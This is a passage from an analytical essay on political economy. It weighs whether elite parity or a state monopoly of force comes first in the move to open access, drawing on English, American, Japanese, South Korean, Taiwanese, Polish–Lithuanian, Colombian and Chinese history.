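The settlement protected the elite's existing privileges and created new ones. In 1714 the government owed £15 million of its £40 million debt to three privileged companies: the Bank of England, the East India Company and the South Sea Company. The Bubble Act of 1720 made it harder to form others. Elections were rarely contested, and in 1761 only 41 of 245 English constituencies held a contest, according to figures that North and colleagues cite.

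Losing power was still dangerous. Under Queen Anne, the Tory minister Bolingbroke tried to destroy the Whigs as a party, and their future leader Robert Walpole went to prison. When the Whigs returned to office, Walpole had Bolingbroke impeached. Bolingbroke fled to France in 1715 and lost his title and estates. North and colleagues judge that the threat of death or exile restrained factions in Britain until the mid-eighteenth century.

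North and colleagues date political control of the British military to the eighteenth century, but that date is hard to make more precise. By their book's standards, a country lacks such control if serving officers sit in its legislature as officers. Yet the book also reports complaints that growing numbers of army and navy officers sat in Walpole's House of Commons. The late 1740s are a reasonable date for Britain as a whole. In 1745 supporters of the exiled Stuarts raised an army in the Scottish Highlands and marched as far as Derby, in the English Midlands. The government defeated them in 1746, then disarmed the Highland clans and abolished the private courts of Scottish landowners.

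If that date is about right, the bargain between Crown and Parliament came more than half a century before the state controlled all armed force. Open access came nearly a century after that. The Reform Act of 1832 redistributed seats in Parliament among people with property. It also required voters to register, which led the parties to build permanent local organizations. In 1844 Parliament let companies form by registration, and over the next 20 years their number rose from about 700 to about 10,000.

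The parity reading fits England best between 1688 and 1714, if parity means the ability to withhold money and cooperation. It explains why nobody became an autocrat, but not why Britain opened access in the 1830s and 1840s, long after Whig dominance had replaced the balance of 1689. The concentration reading fits that later period better, since force was already unified and Parliament could rely on it. Yet the delay of almost a century suggests that unified force was at most a background condition. The more immediate pressure came from wealthy outsiders who wanted company charters and seats in Parliament.

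### Thirteen states with their own soldiers

In North America, none of the 13 colonies that broke away from Britain could control the others. Olson saw this as one reason the United States became a democracy, along with the British example and the mix of religious and economic groups within many colonies. The union is harder to explain with his general theory than he acknowledged, because the rival colonies were geographically separate and each had its own legislature and militia. Their union therefore had to rest mainly on fear of European empires and of one another.

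The United States began with almost no central force. In 1784 Congress cut the army to 80 men. When indebted farmers closed courts in western Massachusetts two years later, the national government had too few troops to respond, and wealthy merchants paid for a state army to suppress the revolt. The revolt helped persuade elites in other states to accept a stronger national government.

The Constitution of 1787 allowed Congress to raise an army but not to fund it for more than two years at a time. The states kept their militias and appointed their officers. James Madison defended this arrangement in *Federalist No. 46* (1788), estimating that the country could support a federal army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men and that nearly half a million militiamen would oppose it if it threatened their liberty. His argument is almost exactly the parity reading, with the states in place of armed factions.

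Americans came close to fighting over the presidency in 1801. The presidential election had ended in a tie, and the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to break it. The governors of Pennsylvania and Virginia prepared their militias in case Congress tried to keep Thomas Jefferson out of office. Jefferson took office peacefully, though nobody can know how much the militia preparations contributed.

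### Company charters and the fear of faction

The founders expected balance to restrain factions, and they distrusted both parties and business corporations. Madison warned in 1791 that corporations were "powerful machines" that had greatly influenced public affairs in Europe. He was opposing a national bank proposed by Treasury Secretary Alexander Hamilton, who had openly hoped that the government's creditors would unite behind its financial policy. Congress chartered the bank but created no other corporation until 1816.

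Most of the change took place in the states, which had chartered about 600 banks by 1832. Legislatures liked charters because companies paid for them and because they could be used to reward friends. In several states, the payments supplied between a fifth and a half of all revenue. In New York, Martin Van Buren's faction changed the constitution in 1821 so that a bank charter needed the votes of two-thirds of the legislature. Only his faction could gather that many, and the banks it favored helped pay for its campaigns. The faction lost the lower house after a financial panic in 1837, and the next year New York let anyone who met fixed conditions open a bank.

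A wider debt crisis spread general incorporation laws, which let people form a company without a special act of the legislature. States had borrowed heavily for banks, canals and railroads after promoters promised that taxpayers would never have to pay. By 1842 eight states and the territory of Florida had defaulted. Between 1842 and 1851, twelve states wrote new constitutions, of which eleven limited public borrowing and eight required general incorporation laws. North and colleagues call this an economic solution to a political problem. Voters wanted the companies but feared that politicians would trade charters for support. Once charters were open to everyone, politicians could no longer trade them in this way. Wallis likewise dates the broad use of impersonal rules to the mid-nineteenth century.

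This is the best evidence from either country for the parity reading. Parties that expected to lose some elections had reason to prefer a rule that their opponents could not exploit. The parties' strength lay in votes, however, and a tax revolt may have mattered as much as their rivalry. The central army, which had fewer than 10,000 men in 1845, played almost no part.

A defender of the concentration reading could answer that the states supplied the necessary force. A bank in Ohio did not need an armed patron, because the state's courts and sheriffs faced no private armies. That is a fair reply, but it changes the claim to one about consolidated control within each state. Such control was enough for general incorporation, even though the country as a whole had many separate forces.

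### The Civil War

North and colleagues write in their book that the United States had consolidated political control of its military by 1800, but in their 2006 paper they state that a society in civil war lacks such control by definition. The events of 1861 suggest that the country had never fully had this control, though it may have had it in 1800 and lost it in 1861. When Abraham Lincoln asked the states for 75,000 militiamen that April, the governors of six slave states refused, and four of those states soon joined the rebellion. The regular army had only about 16,000 men, and more than a quarter of its officers left to serve the Confederacy.

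This creates a problem for the theory, which requires the military condition to come first, because North and colleagues also argue that the United States had established open access by the early 1850s. These claims conflict, and the claim about the early 1850s is easier to drop. In 1860 nearly 4 million of the country's 31 million people were slaves, who had no right to form organizations or even to keep their own earnings. The United States had opened access for white men but denied it to a large part of the population.

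Parity between Northern and Southern elites helped them preserve slavery, a privilege maintained at the expense of people outside their bargain. In *Political Stability and Civil War* (1998), Weingast argued that politicians from the two sections protected slavery by admitting free and slave states in pairs. Equal numbers in the Senate let each section block laws that threatened it. The balance ended when California entered as a free state in 1850, and Southern leaders lost their most dependable safeguard.

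Olson's point about mixed populations helps explain why the American stalemate ended in war while the English one after 1689 did not. Whigs and Tories lived in the same counties, so neither could break away with its own territory. Slaveholders could secede because they were concentrated in one region, with state governments and militias already in place.

The Civil War centralized force on a scale nobody had planned. The Union army grew to about a million men by 1865, and the federal government drafted soldiers directly from 1863. Its debt rose from about $65 million to $2.7 billion. The war killed at least 620,000 soldiers. Victory allowed the federal government to abolish slavery and write equal protection of the laws into the Constitution, over the opposition of the elite that had governed the South.

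For Black Americans, the concentration reading fits the years from 1861 to the early 1870s much better than the parity reading. Elite bargaining had kept them enslaved until a central army freed them. But the concentration reading does not explain why the gains failed to last. Federal troops stopped protecting the remaining Republican governments in the South in 1877, when Northern politicians no longer thought the effort worthwhile. White Southerners then used violence and new state laws to take the vote away from Black Southerners. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900, even though no army in the country could have challenged the federal government by then.

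## Japan, South Korea and Taiwan: force unified before access opened

The governments of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each defeated or disarmed their armed opponents at home long before their citizens could compete freely for power. In England, by contrast, the Crown and Parliament struck their bargain decades before the state disarmed its last rivals. Wallis and North predicted that a monopoly of force would not let a government impose impersonal rules on powerful groups that oppose those rules. If that prediction is wrong, the evidence is most likely to come from these three countries.

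### How Japan's government disarmed its own supporters

Until 1868 armed lords ruled Japan under the strongest of them, the shogun. He directly ruled only 15 percent of the country, according to *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018). Some 260 domains covered most of the rest, each with its own army, taxes and laws, and Japan had no national army or treasury. Force had been dispersed in this way for more than two centuries, while the country was at peace and hereditary privilege was rigid.

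American warships ended this isolation in 1853, and the shogun's government gave in to one foreign demand after another. In 1868 four of the larger domains, led by Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name. The new leaders had no army of their own, only the soldiers of the domains they came from. In 1871 they brought several thousand of those soldiers to Tokyo as an imperial guard, then abolished the domains. None of the lords fought. They kept a tenth of their old revenue as personal income, and the government took over their debts.

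Koyama and colleagues explain the speed of this unification with a model in which a country is a line with a foreign threat at each end. A government's strength falls with distance from its base, and its costs rise with the square of the strength it builds. In an invented example, each threat has a strength of 10 and a government loses 1 unit of strength per unit of distance. In a country 4 units long, one government in the middle needs a strength of 12 to hold both ends, which costs 144. Two governments, one at each end, would spend 100 each, or 200 in total. In a country 20 units long, a single government would need a strength of 20 and spend 400, so dividing the country is cheaper. Koyama and colleagues use this logic to explain why Japan centralized under foreign pressure while the much larger Chinese empire, with Russia on one side and Western navies on the other, loosened central control.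 Foreign threats mattered in all three countries, though neither the parity reading nor the concentration reading includes them.

The samurai, the hereditary warriors who had won the civil war, lost more than the lords did. A conscription law of 1873 made commoners liable for military service, which ended the samurai's exclusive right to bear arms. The government still paid them hereditary stipends, which took up roughly a third of its spending. In 1876 it forced them to exchange the stipends for government bonds and banned them from wearing swords. The great lords received enough to found the country's largest bank, but many ordinary samurai could not live on the interest.

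The last and largest of several samurai rebellions began in Satsuma in 1877 under Saigō Takamori, who had helped overthrow the shogun and had led the imperial guard. The government sent more than 50,000 soldiers, many of them conscripts, and won in about eight months. After that, no one in Japan could challenge the state by force.

This is awkward for Wallis and North, because the government took privileges from the class that had put it in power. It also let commoners choose their occupations and buy and sell land, and these rules outlasted the men who introduced them. The rules, which soldiers enforced, were largely impersonal, though a man could escape conscription by paying 270 yen, far more than most families could afford.

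Wallis and North can partly answer the Japanese case. Koyama and colleagues note that the shogun's government had already planned reforms much like those of its successors, and that the shogunate and its opponents disagreed less about reform than China's leaders did. The leaders of the strongest domains therefore largely agreed on a central state before any national army existed. These leaders also paid the lords, who were best able to resist. Force decided the outcome only for ordinary samurai, whose former leaders had turned against samurai privileges.

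### The balance between Satsuma and Chōshū

A small group of men, mostly from Satsuma and Chōshū, ran the new state. Chōshū men dominated the army and Satsuma men the navy, and neither side could easily govern without the other. Through seven consecutive cabinets from 1885 to 1898, prime ministers came alternately from the two domains. The two groups had parity inside a unified state, but they maintained it by sharing offices, as elites do in any limited access order.

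The legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer and the political scientist Frances Rosenbluth argued in *The Politics of Oligarchy* (1995) that rivalry among Japan's oligarchs destroyed the group's exclusive hold on politics. They compared the oligarchs to a cartel, a group of companies that agree to keep prices high. All the members gain if the agreement holds, but each can gain more by breaking it. Ramseyer and Rosenbluth argued that some oligarchs broke their agreement by seeking support outside the ruling group. Ōkuma Shigenobu and Itagaki Taisuke turned to political parties, and Itō Hirobumi, who had written much of the constitution, later did the same.

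The parties could also withhold new spending. Under the constitution of 1889, the government could reuse the previous year's budget if the elected lower house rejected a new one, but it needed the house's consent to spend more, and it kept needing more because it was building a modern army and navy. By 1898 two party leaders headed a cabinet, and from 1924 to 1932 the leaders of the main parties took turns as prime minister. In 1925 parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 25, which raised the electorate from about 3 million to about 12 million. Up to this point the parity reading fits Japan well.

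But the oligarchs' rivalry also put the army beyond civilian control. Yamagata Aritomo, the Chōshū general who built the conscript army, feared that elected politicians would one day take it over. According to Ramseyer and Rosenbluth, he made the military highly independent to protect his own power from hostile politicians for at least as long as he lived. From 1878 the general staff reported to the emperor rather than the cabinet. From 1900 only serving generals and admirals could be ministers of the army and navy, so either service could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister and refusing to supply another. The army did this in 1912, after the cabinet refused to pay for two new divisions.

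Hiwatari (1995), writing on a mailing list for scholars of Japan, asked why the parties couldn't bring the military under control if they were as powerful in the 1920s as this account claims. Part of the answer is that the constitution gave command to the emperor, and only the emperor could propose an amendment. The parties also failed to act together. In 1930 the cabinet accepted limits on the fleet that the naval staff opposed. The main opposition party accused the cabinet of violating the emperor's right of command, even though defending cabinet control would have protected its own future governments. Group B made the same mistake in Weingast's game when it stood aside while the ruler robbed group A.

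In September 1931 Japan's army in Manchuria began to conquer the region without the cabinet's approval. Naval officers murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932, and no party leader headed another cabinet until after the Second World War. In February 1936 about 1,400 soldiers seized the center of Tokyo and killed several leading officials, including the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had tried to hold down military spending. The army crushed the mutiny but used the fear it had caused to impose its demands on the government. It blocked the formation of one cabinet in 1937 and brought down another in 1940, the year the parties dissolved themselves.

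By the standards of *Violence and Social Orders*, Japan had unified its forces by 1877 but did not consolidate control of them before 1945. Each service answered to an emperor who rarely gave orders, so in practice it answered to nobody. This supports the idea that unified force is dangerous without political control. It also counts against the parity reading, because a fairly even rivalry among the founders led one of them to free the army from every civilian authority, including his own colleagues.

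The American occupation that began in 1945 disbanded the army and navy, redistributed farmland and broke up the largest family-owned business groups. The 1947 constitution required every minister to be a civilian. Japan already had parties, companies and unions to build on, but a foreign army removed the main obstacle to open access.

### South Korea's land reform and its armed guardians

*In the Shadow of Violence* (2013), edited by North, Wallis and colleagues, applies the theory of limited and open access to nine developing countries. Most of the book is about how a limited access order can become richer and less violent, which North and colleagues consider more urgent than the transition to open access. Jong-Sung You's chapter on South Korea, *Transition from a Limited Access Order to an Open Access Order*, instead argues that the country had met the doorstep conditions and begun the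 transition.

When Japanese rule ended in 1945, the richest 2.7 percent of rural households owned two-thirds of Korea's farmland and 58 percent owned none. The American military government sold former Japanese land to tenants in 1948. From 1950 to 1952, Syngman Rhee's new republic bought all holdings above three hectares and transferred them to the tenants. Many landlords had already sold their land in anticipation. Altogether, 52 percent of the farmland changed hands, and the share of farming households that were tenants fell from 49 to 7 percent. Landlords received bonds worth one and a half times their annual crop, but inflation soon wiped out much of the bonds' value.

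The three-hectare ceiling applied to everyone, as an impersonal rule would, but the landlords it constrained were already weak because many had collaborated with the Japanese. Communist North Korea had given its peasants free land in 1946, and even the party that represented southern landlords did not openly oppose reform, but only tried to delay it and raise the price. Rhee did not depend on the landlords, so he was not enforcing the rule against his own allies.

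The timing also does not fit a simple version of the view that concentrated coercion comes first. Guerrillas were still fighting the South Korean government when land reform began, and the state gained a monopoly of force only during the Korean War of 1950–53. In You's view, the reform helped to create that monopoly by taking away the guerrillas' main appeal to the peasants.

Once Rhee had a monopoly on force, he handed out new privileges, as Wallis and North would expect. His government sold factories taken from the Japanese at 25 to 30 percent of their market value, usually to their managers or to people with political connections, and the buyers paid part of their gain back to his party. Some of these buyers founded chaebols, the family-owned business groups that still dominate the economy.

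Student protests over a rigged election drove Rhee from office in 1960. A year later General Park Chung-hee overthrew the elected government that followed, using a few thousand soldiers from an army of about 600,000. The coup illustrates Myerson's point about coordination, since a small force was enough once other officers expected it to win. Park filled the ruling party and the intelligence service with officers, both to reward their loyalty and to prevent another coup. In 1972 he abolished direct presidential elections and took the power to appoint a third of the legislature. In the 1978 election the main opposition party won 32.8 percent of the vote and Park's party 31.7 percent, but with its appointed members Park's side had 145 seats to the opposition's 61.

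The head of the intelligence service shot Park dead in October 1979. That December General Chun Doo-hwan seized control of the army, and in May 1980 he extended martial law and took over the government. His troops killed many people while suppressing an uprising in Kwangju. Chun belonged to Hanahoe, a secret society of officers who promoted one another. So although South Korea had a single army, a faction of its officers could take control of it.

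The economy grew rapidly under both generals, with income per head rising from $1,458 in 1960 to $7,374 in 1987 in constant prices. But property was still insecure for anyone without political connections. In the early 1970s Park rescued indebted chaebols by freezing repayment of private loans, at the expense of 209,896 registered lenders, most of them small savers. In 1985 Chun's government broke up Kukje, the seventh-largest chaebol, after its owner reportedly refused to pay large bribes, and distributed its 23 companies among groups that had given more.

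Still, the state gradually came to depend more on the people it controlled. Sales of the ten largest chaebols rose from 15 percent of national output in 1974 to 67 percent in 1984. (These figures overstate the chaebols' share of the economy, because sales count the same materials each time they pass between firms, but the trend is clear.) Schooling had also spread quickly, partly because families who owned land could pay for it. By the 1980s the country had a large middle class and a student movement that repression had failed to destroy.

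In June 1987 office workers joined students and factory workers in demonstrations for direct presidential elections that drew hundreds of thousands of people. Chun considered using the army but gave in. According to You, he apparently could not risk another massacre like the one in Kwangju, and the United States urged him not to use the army. His chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, another former general and Hanahoe member, won the election that December with about 37 percent of the vote because two candidates split the opposition vote. The regime therefore accepted a contest it had a fair chance of winning, as Fearon's version of Przeworski's argument would predict.

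South Korea's rival organizations gained much of their strength after Chun's side had conceded. The chaebols were the strongest organizations outside the government, but they were the generals' partners. Workers struck more than 3,000 times in 1987, mostly after the concession, and union membership nearly doubled between 1986 and 1989. Many of today's business associations and campaign groups date from the first three years of democracy. Before the concession, there was a broad movement that could bring cities to a halt. It was strong enough to win elections but not, for some years, to balance the chaebols, whose influence grew as politicians came to need money for campaigns. You dates the transition to open access only from the financial crisis of 1997, after which Kim Dae-jung's government opened the banks to outside competition and forced the chaebols to disclose more about their finances.

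Civilian control of the army also came after the elections. Kim Young-sam, a civilian who had long opposed the generals, became president in February 1993. Within two weeks he dismissed the army's chief of staff and the head of military intelligence, both members of Hanahoe, and he later removed the society's other leading officers. In 1996 a court convicted Chun and Roh of treason and corruption. The army stayed out of politics the next year when voters elected Kim Dae-jung, whom the generals had once condemned to death. You argues that South Korea met the doorstep conditions only after 1987, and that the rule of law reached elites and ordinary people together instead of starting with elites, as it had in Europe.

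### The martial law attempt of December 2024

The published version of the chapter reported that South Korea had seen "no successful or attempted coup" since 1987. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. His opponents held a majority in the National Assembly and had blocked much of his program. Parity is supposed to make this kind of stalemate safe, but Yoon tried to end it using soldiers.

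The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Kim (2026) reported in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that lawmakers broke through a blockade of armed soldiers and police to reach the chamber. All 190 who got in, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after it began. Yoon's cabinet lifted the decree before dawn.

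Special forces broke windows to enter the Assembly building, but they did not fire on anyone or clear the chamber. Commanders later testified that they had received orders to drag lawmakers out. One colonel said he had told the troops following him to stop before a bridge on the way there. The Constitutional Court, which unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025, credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

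The criminal courts then punished the people who gave the orders. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. He appealed, prosecutors asked for the death penalty, and the ruling is due on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for using his security guards to resist arrest. Yoon was also convicted of sending drones over the North Korean capital to provoke a clash that would justify martial law. On December 4 an appeals court cut that sentence from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The court also gave his former defense minister 23 years and the former head of military counterintelligence 10.

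The judges have not always sided with the new government's prosecutors. Besides reducing those sentences, they acquitted Yoon of perjury, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in November, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges* (2026).

In 1961 and 1980 generals overthrew civilians, but in 2024 the elected commander-in-chief misused an army that was, on paper, under full political control. Troops deployed on his orders, so civilian command did not protect the Assembly. The other half of the doorstep condition, a shared belief about when anyone may use force against other members of the elite, did protect it. The lawmakers, the judges and enough of the officers held that belief. The escape was still narrower than the court record suggests, because the result might have been different if a few more officers had obeyed or a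 few dozen lawmakers had arrived too late.

### Taiwan's party army

Taiwan's ruling party controlled its army much more tightly than Park or Chun controlled theirs. The Kuomintang, or Nationalist Party, took over the island from Japan in 1945 and killed many thousands of people while suppressing an uprising in 1947. After losing the Chinese civil war, it moved its government there in 1949, along with about 600,000 soldiers. On the mainland, semi-independent generals had often ignored its leader, Chiang Kai-shek. In Taiwan he placed political officers and party cells throughout the army, under the direction of his son Chiang Ching-kuo. In 1955 he put under house arrest Sun Li-jen, the best-known general to have opposed the political officers. The party kept the island under martial law for 38 years.

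The party also carried out a sweeping land reform, capping rents in 1949 and starting to transfer land to tenants in 1953. The reformers came from the mainland and owned no land in Taiwan, so they lost nothing by it. As in South Korea, the state broke the power of a landed class it did not depend on, and fear of a communist neighbor gave it a strong reason to do so.

In Taiwan, the Kuomintang kept the best privileges for itself and its supporters. The party owned companies, the state ran the banks and heavy industry, and legislators elected on the mainland in the 1940s held their seats for more than 40 years. But the party left most small business to the island's native-born majority, who built thousands of firms that sold to foreign customers. It also allowed local elections from the early 1950s. Although it banned new parties, independents could run, and over time they learned to work together.

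Opposition politicians founded the Democratic Progressive Party in September 1986, when forming a new party was still illegal. Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, did not arrest them, and he ended martial law the following July. Voters elected a whole new legislature in 1992 and chose the president directly in 1996. The Kuomintang won both elections. It had good reason to expect to win, because it had more money than its opponents, strong local networks and a record of rapid economic growth.

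The opposition had no soldiers and could not have stopped the army in 1986, so elite parity in armed strength cannot explain why Taiwan opened. The party's dependence on the United States explains more. American aid had supported the budget until 1965, and American weapons and a defense treaty deterred an invasion. In 1979 the United States recognized Beijing instead, and it ended the treaty a year later. Taiwan then relied on the goodwill of Congress for arms. In 1984 gangsters working for Taiwan's military intelligence murdered a critical journalist, Henry Liu, at his home in California, and members of Congress threatened to stop arms sales. The government therefore had much to gain from looking different from its communist rival.

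An outside power can thus have the same ability to withhold support that the reconciled account expects of banks, taxpayers and churches at home. But American support had been just as important in the 1950s and 1960s, when it helped keep Taiwan's dictatorship in power. In South Korea, the United States accepted the coups of 1961 and 1980. Because both regimes depended on the United States, they were sensitive to what Americans wanted, which changed over time.

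Party control prevented coups but left another danger, because officers were loyal to one party. Hau Pei-tsun, a general who had commanded the armed forces for eight years, became premier in 1990 and continued to meet with senior commanders. President Lee Teng-hui, the first president born in Taiwan, forced him out in 1993. The main test of whether the army would serve under another party came in 2000, when the Democratic Progressive Party won the presidency and the generals accepted its candidate as their commander.

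### Weighing the prediction

The three countries show that a monopoly of force, secure political control and open competition can emerge far apart in time. Some of the dates below are judgments, since none of these changes happened in a single day.

| Country | State has no armed rivals at home | Army securely under political control | Open national elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1877 | After 1945 | 1925 for men, lost by 1940; 1946 for all adults |
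| South Korea | 1953 | 1993–1997 | 1987 |
| Taiwan | Early 1950s | Under one party from the 1950s; under either party from 2000 | 1992–1996 |

These dates do not fit Wallis and North's claim, in *Coordination and Coercion*, that governments gain a monopoly on legitimate violence through coordination. South Korea and Taiwan gained their monopolies through war, repression and American help, when they had few independent organizations of any kind. Wallis and North could reply that the generals' monopolies were not yet legitimate. But if a monopoly counts as legitimate only after powerful groups have accepted impersonal rules, the claim is true by definition.

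Their narrower prediction fits these cases better. In South Korea and Taiwan, governments with a monopoly of force spent more than 30 years granting privileges to their friends, and they opened political competition only when refusing had become damaging to them. Neither government imposed general rules on the groups it relied on. Japan in the 1870s comes closest to a counterexample, though its leaders had broadly agreed on reform beforehand and stopped well short of open access.

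These cases still give some support to the view that concentrated coercion comes first. In both South Korea and Taiwan, the state broke the landlords' power, and the children of former tenants later filled the schools, small firms and protest movements that pressed for open politics. You contrasts them with the Philippines, where land reform failed, landlords kept private armies, insurgencies continued for decades and officers repeatedly attempted coups after democracy returned in 1986. A comparison of three countries can't separate the effects of land reform from those of the communist threat that prompted it, or of the monopoly of force that the reform helped to build. It does suggest that a strong state can change which groups become powerful, and therefore what the powerful later want.

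These cases give less support to the view that elite parity comes first. No opposition in South Korea or Taiwan ever matched the army, and in Japan a real balance among the founders ended in military rule. The successful challengers had far less power than the government, but enough to make repression damaging to it through strikes, exports, votes and foreign opinion. Some of that power came from abroad. The United States disarmed Japan and supplied the armies of the other two, so we cannot tell from these cases what a unified army would have done without a powerful foreign patron.

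## States that met only one condition, and statistical tests of both

England, the United States and the East Asian democracies all ended up with both a unified army and groups able to restrain its commander, so it is hard to tell how much each condition contributed. Other states had only one of the two for generations. Poland–Lithuania and Colombia had evenly matched elites but never brought all armed force under one command. In imperial China, no domestic group could match the ruler for long.

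### Poland–Lithuania's equal nobles

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, formed in 1569, had an unusually large nobility, roughly 6 to 10 percent of the population. By law, a noble who owned a few fields had the same rights as one who owned hundreds of villages. Any noble could vote in person for the king. From 1573 each new king had to promise to call the parliament, the Sejm, at least every two years and to raise no taxes without its consent. He could not jail a landowning noble without a court conviction. The nobles thus had much of what North, Wallis and Weingast call rule of law for elites a century before the English settlement of 1689.

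Only nobles had these rights. A statute of 1496 had barred townspeople from buying country estates and tied most peasants to their villages, and the nobles kept such privileges for almost three centuries. By reserving privileges for themselves, they behaved like the two specialists in violence.

Nobles who were equal in law also differed greatly in strength. The richest families, the magnates, kept private armies, some with thousands of men, and many poor nobles voted as their patrons told them to. But no family could dominate the rest, and all of them feared that a king might, so they kept the royal army small.

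The nobles' best-known safeguard was the liberum veto, which let a single deputy end a session of the Sejm and cancel everything it had passed. A deputy first broke up a session this way in 1652. If a chamber has 170 deputies and each has a 1 percent chance of objecting, or of taking a bribe to object, the chance that nobody objects is only 18 percent. Under majority rule, a foreign ambassador would have to bribe about half the deputies to block the same law. In the 30-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

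On the reconciled account, a unified army is safe when civilians can refuse to pay for it. In Poland–Lithuania any single deputy could refuse, so there was hardly any army for civilians to control. In 1717 the Sejm limited the army to 24,000 men and provided too little money to support even that number. Prussia had far fewer people but about 80,000 soldiers by 1740.

Russia and Prussia understood that the veto served their interests, and in 1764 they agreed to protect it. In 1772 they and Austria took almost a third of the Commonwealth's territory. That loss persuaded many nobles to support reform. In 1788 the Sejm voted for an army of 100,000, and in 1791 it abolished the veto and let townspeople buy land and hold some offices. It also took the vote from landless nobles, because magnates controlled so many of them. A group of magnates asked Russia to restore the old liberties. Russian troops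 invaded in 1792, and by 1795 the three neighbors had divided the rest of the country.

The nobles had balanced one another's power for two centuries without opening access to anyone else, and they began to widen it only after a foreign threat made their privileges dangerous to them. We can't know how far the reforms of 1791 would have gone, because the partitions cut them short. The case therefore suggests that a state without a common army may not survive among strong neighbors. It is weaker evidence that such a state could never open from within.

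### Colombia's power-sharing pact

In Colombia, too, neither side could destroy the other. The Liberal and Conservative parties fought a civil war from the late 1940s to the late 1950s that killed about 200,000 people. General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla seized power in 1953, and rival party leaders joined to remove him four years later. They then agreed on the National Front, a pact under which the two parties alternated the presidency from 1958 to 1974 and divided the seats in Congress, the cabinet and most government jobs equally. For most of that period, ordinary laws needed a two-thirds majority in Congress, so neither party could govern alone.

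The pact wrote parity into the constitution and largely ended the war between the parties. But it was an agreement to share privileges, under which nobody could win office except as a Liberal or a Conservative. Rojas ran as a Conservative in 1970 and narrowly lost an election that many Colombians believed the government had stolen. Some of his supporters later helped found the M-19 guerrilla movement. Other guerrilla armies, including the FARC, had already formed in the mid-1960s.

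The two parties also did not use the peace between them to gain control of the countryside. A 1965 decree, which Congress made permanent in 1968, allowed the army to arm civilians for self-defense. In the 1980s landowners and drug traffickers built private armies, known as paramilitaries, partly under cover of that law.

In *The Monopoly of Violence*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos (2013) explain why an elected government may not disarm such groups. In their model, paramilitaries care about policy and can influence elections, so the politicians they favor have less reason to eliminate them. Suppose an armed group controls two towns with 1,000 voters each. In the hostile town, the president would get 300 votes in a free election, but the group can deliver 700. In the friendly town, he would get 650 votes in a free election, and the group can add only 50. If he can send troops to only one town,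 he will send them to the friendly one and leave the group in charge of the hostile one, where it intimidates more voters.

Acemoglu and colleagues tested the model on Colombian data from 1991 to 2006 and found that paramilitaries significantly affected elections for both Congress and the presidency. The groups tended to persist where they delivered votes to presidential candidates with views close to their own, and the effect was larger where those candidates would otherwise have done badly. Votes in Congress also pointed to a possible exchange. In their slides on the study, they describe a symbiotic relationship in which paramilitaries supply votes and friendly legislators, and the executive supplies the laws and policies that the paramilitaries want.

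The data expose a weakness in the parity reading, which assumes that electoral rivalry makes politicians want neutral rules. In Colombia, competition for votes also gave politicians a reason to leave private armies in place, because a close race makes every bloc of votes more valuable. Evenly matched parties may therefore fail to create the neutral force that their rules require, even when they have stopped fighting each other. The data begin 17 years after the National Front ended, so they do not test the pact itself.

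### Imperial China's lone ruler

China first came under a single central government in 221 BCE, when the ruler of Qin defeated the last of his rivals. He replaced hereditary lords with appointed officials and standardized the currency, weights and script. China broke up and reunited under later dynasties, but it usually had a single government. Dincecco and Wang (2017), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development over the Long Run*, calculate that between 1000 and 1799 China had an average of 1.5 sovereign states and Europe nearly 85.

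Dincecco and Wang ask why war helped parliaments in Europe but strengthened emperors in China. They count 1,468 major land conflicts in China and 856 in Europe over the same eight centuries, so the amount of fighting can't be the reason. Most of the European conflicts were battles or sieges between rival states, whereas more than 65 percent of the Chinese ones were rebellions or civil wars. Steppe nomads were the opponents in more than 80 percent of China's external conflicts, so the foreign threat usually came from one direction. Europe also didn't start out richer, since western Europe was much less developed than China in the year 1000.

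Their explanation is a game in which a ruler needs money for defense and can either take it by force or offer the elite political representation in return. The elite can submit, bargain or move abroad. In an invented example, the tax is worth 10 to the ruler and the elite's loyalty is worth 8. Representation is worth 5 to the elite and lowers the ruler's payoff by 5, and a dispute over it lowers each side's payoff by 1.

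In Europe another state is close by, so moving is worth 2 to the elite. If the ruler takes the tax without offering representation, the elite demands it. He then gets 9 if he refuses, because the elite leaves, and 12 if he concedes. He does better to offer representation at the start, which avoids the dispute and gives him 13. In China moving abroad would leave the elite 2 worse off, so its threat to leave is not credible. The emperor takes the tax, keeps the elite's loyalty and gets 18.

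The argument also depends on dangerous neighbors. A European ruler who valued loyalty at only 3 would take the tax and let the elite leave, since that gives him 10 and bargaining gives him 8. Dincecco and Wang think European rulers valued loyalty more than this because enemies could attack them from several sides.

Moving abroad is one way to withhold money and obedience, so this account supports the reconciled version of the parity reading. Chinese elites lacked this option because most of their wealth was land, which they could not take with them.

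Dincecco and Wang give two examples of emperors who used rebellion to tighten control. The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) set up more than 500 garrisons of soldier-farmers, many of them in areas prone to revolt. Districts that had more garrisons then have more government offices today. During the Taiping Rebellion of the 1850s and 1860s, the government ran out of money and asked local gentry for help. Gentry nearer the rebels gave more. In return they got larger school quotas, which improved their sons' chances of entering the civil service, and they did not ask for a say in government.

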